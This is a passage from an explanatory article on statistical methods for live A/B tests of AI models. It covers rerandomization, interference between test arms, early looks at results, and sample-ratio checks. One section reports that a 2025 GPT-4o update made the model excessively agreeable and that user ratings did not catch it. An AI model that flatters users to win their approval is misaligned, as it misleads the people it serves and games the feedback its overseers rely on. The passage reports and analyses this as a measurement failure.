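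The search keeps the best of several draws, so a matched test has to repeat it. Each reference run tries 200 new seeds on the stored data, picks the best by the same rule, and applies it to everyone in the test, including users who joined later. A test with 999 runs therefore evaluates about 200,000 candidate splits. An ordinary t-test takes less computation but, as Morgan and Rubin found, is usually too conservative. Microsoft also adjusts its results for the same metrics measured before the test, which can recover much of the lost precision.

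### A live test that raised no alarm

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company compares models on live users. Once a candidate has passed its safety checks and looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users. It then examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and later reversed it. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the company's usual evaluations nor its small user tests had indicated a problem. A better-balanced split would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had no targeted test for excessive agreeableness, and no method of assignment can detect a harm that nobody measures. Ratings measure whether people like a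 reply, and people may well like flattery.

### Users who affect one another

Live tests often violate the no-interference assumption. If a team shares documents written with the variant, colleagues in the control arm are affected too. Shared software can have the same effect. Microsoft warns that improvements in the variant can leak into the control when the two arms share parts of a machine-learning model or its training data. Suppose the variant lowers the failure rate from 10% to 6%, but leakage lowers the control's rate to 8%. The test then shows a two-point improvement instead of the four points a full release would bring.

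The randomization test is still valid for the null hypothesis that nobody's assignment affects anyone's outcome, because under that hypothesis the outcomes would be the same however the traffic was split. But the estimate no longer measures what would happen if everyone switched. Assigning whole teams or organizations reduces the leakage within them but makes the estimate less precise, as described earlier.

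A fault that affects both arms is harder to detect. In one Microsoft News test, a configuration error removed the search box from both arms' pages, so comparing the arms showed nothing wrong. The company found the problem only by comparing users in the test with users outside it, who had received none of the experiment's code.

### Changing the model or looking early

If the developer updates the variant halfway through, its arm no longer represents a single condition. A randomization test over the whole period can still show that at least one version changed some outcome, but the average effect mixes the two versions. She can record the time of the update and estimate each version's effect separately. If a change in the traffic share depended on early results, redrawing all the assignments with the actual shares would be wrong, because different assignments might have led to different shares.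 She can either write down the rule for raising the share and apply it in each redraw, or keep the assignments made before the change fixed and redraw only the later ones.

Repeatedly testing the accumulating data raises the false rejection rate, even when the model never changes. If each look is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten. Testing each of five planned looks at the 1% level keeps the overall false rejection rate at or below 5%, even if the experimenter stops early. If the test will run to its planned end regardless, the experimenter can use the largest standardized difference across the looks as a single statistic and recalculate it for every reference split.

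While a test runs, Microsoft automatically checks whether the ratio of users in the two arms matches the planned ratio. If a platform is meant to split 100,000 users evenly by independent coin tosses but records 50,600 in one arm and 49,400 in the other, the p-value is about 0.00015, so something other than chance has probably removed users. A variant that crashes before the platform logs the visit would cause such an imbalance, and the data from the remaining users would make it look better than it is. Microsoft therefore requires every A/B test to pass this check before anyone analyses the results.
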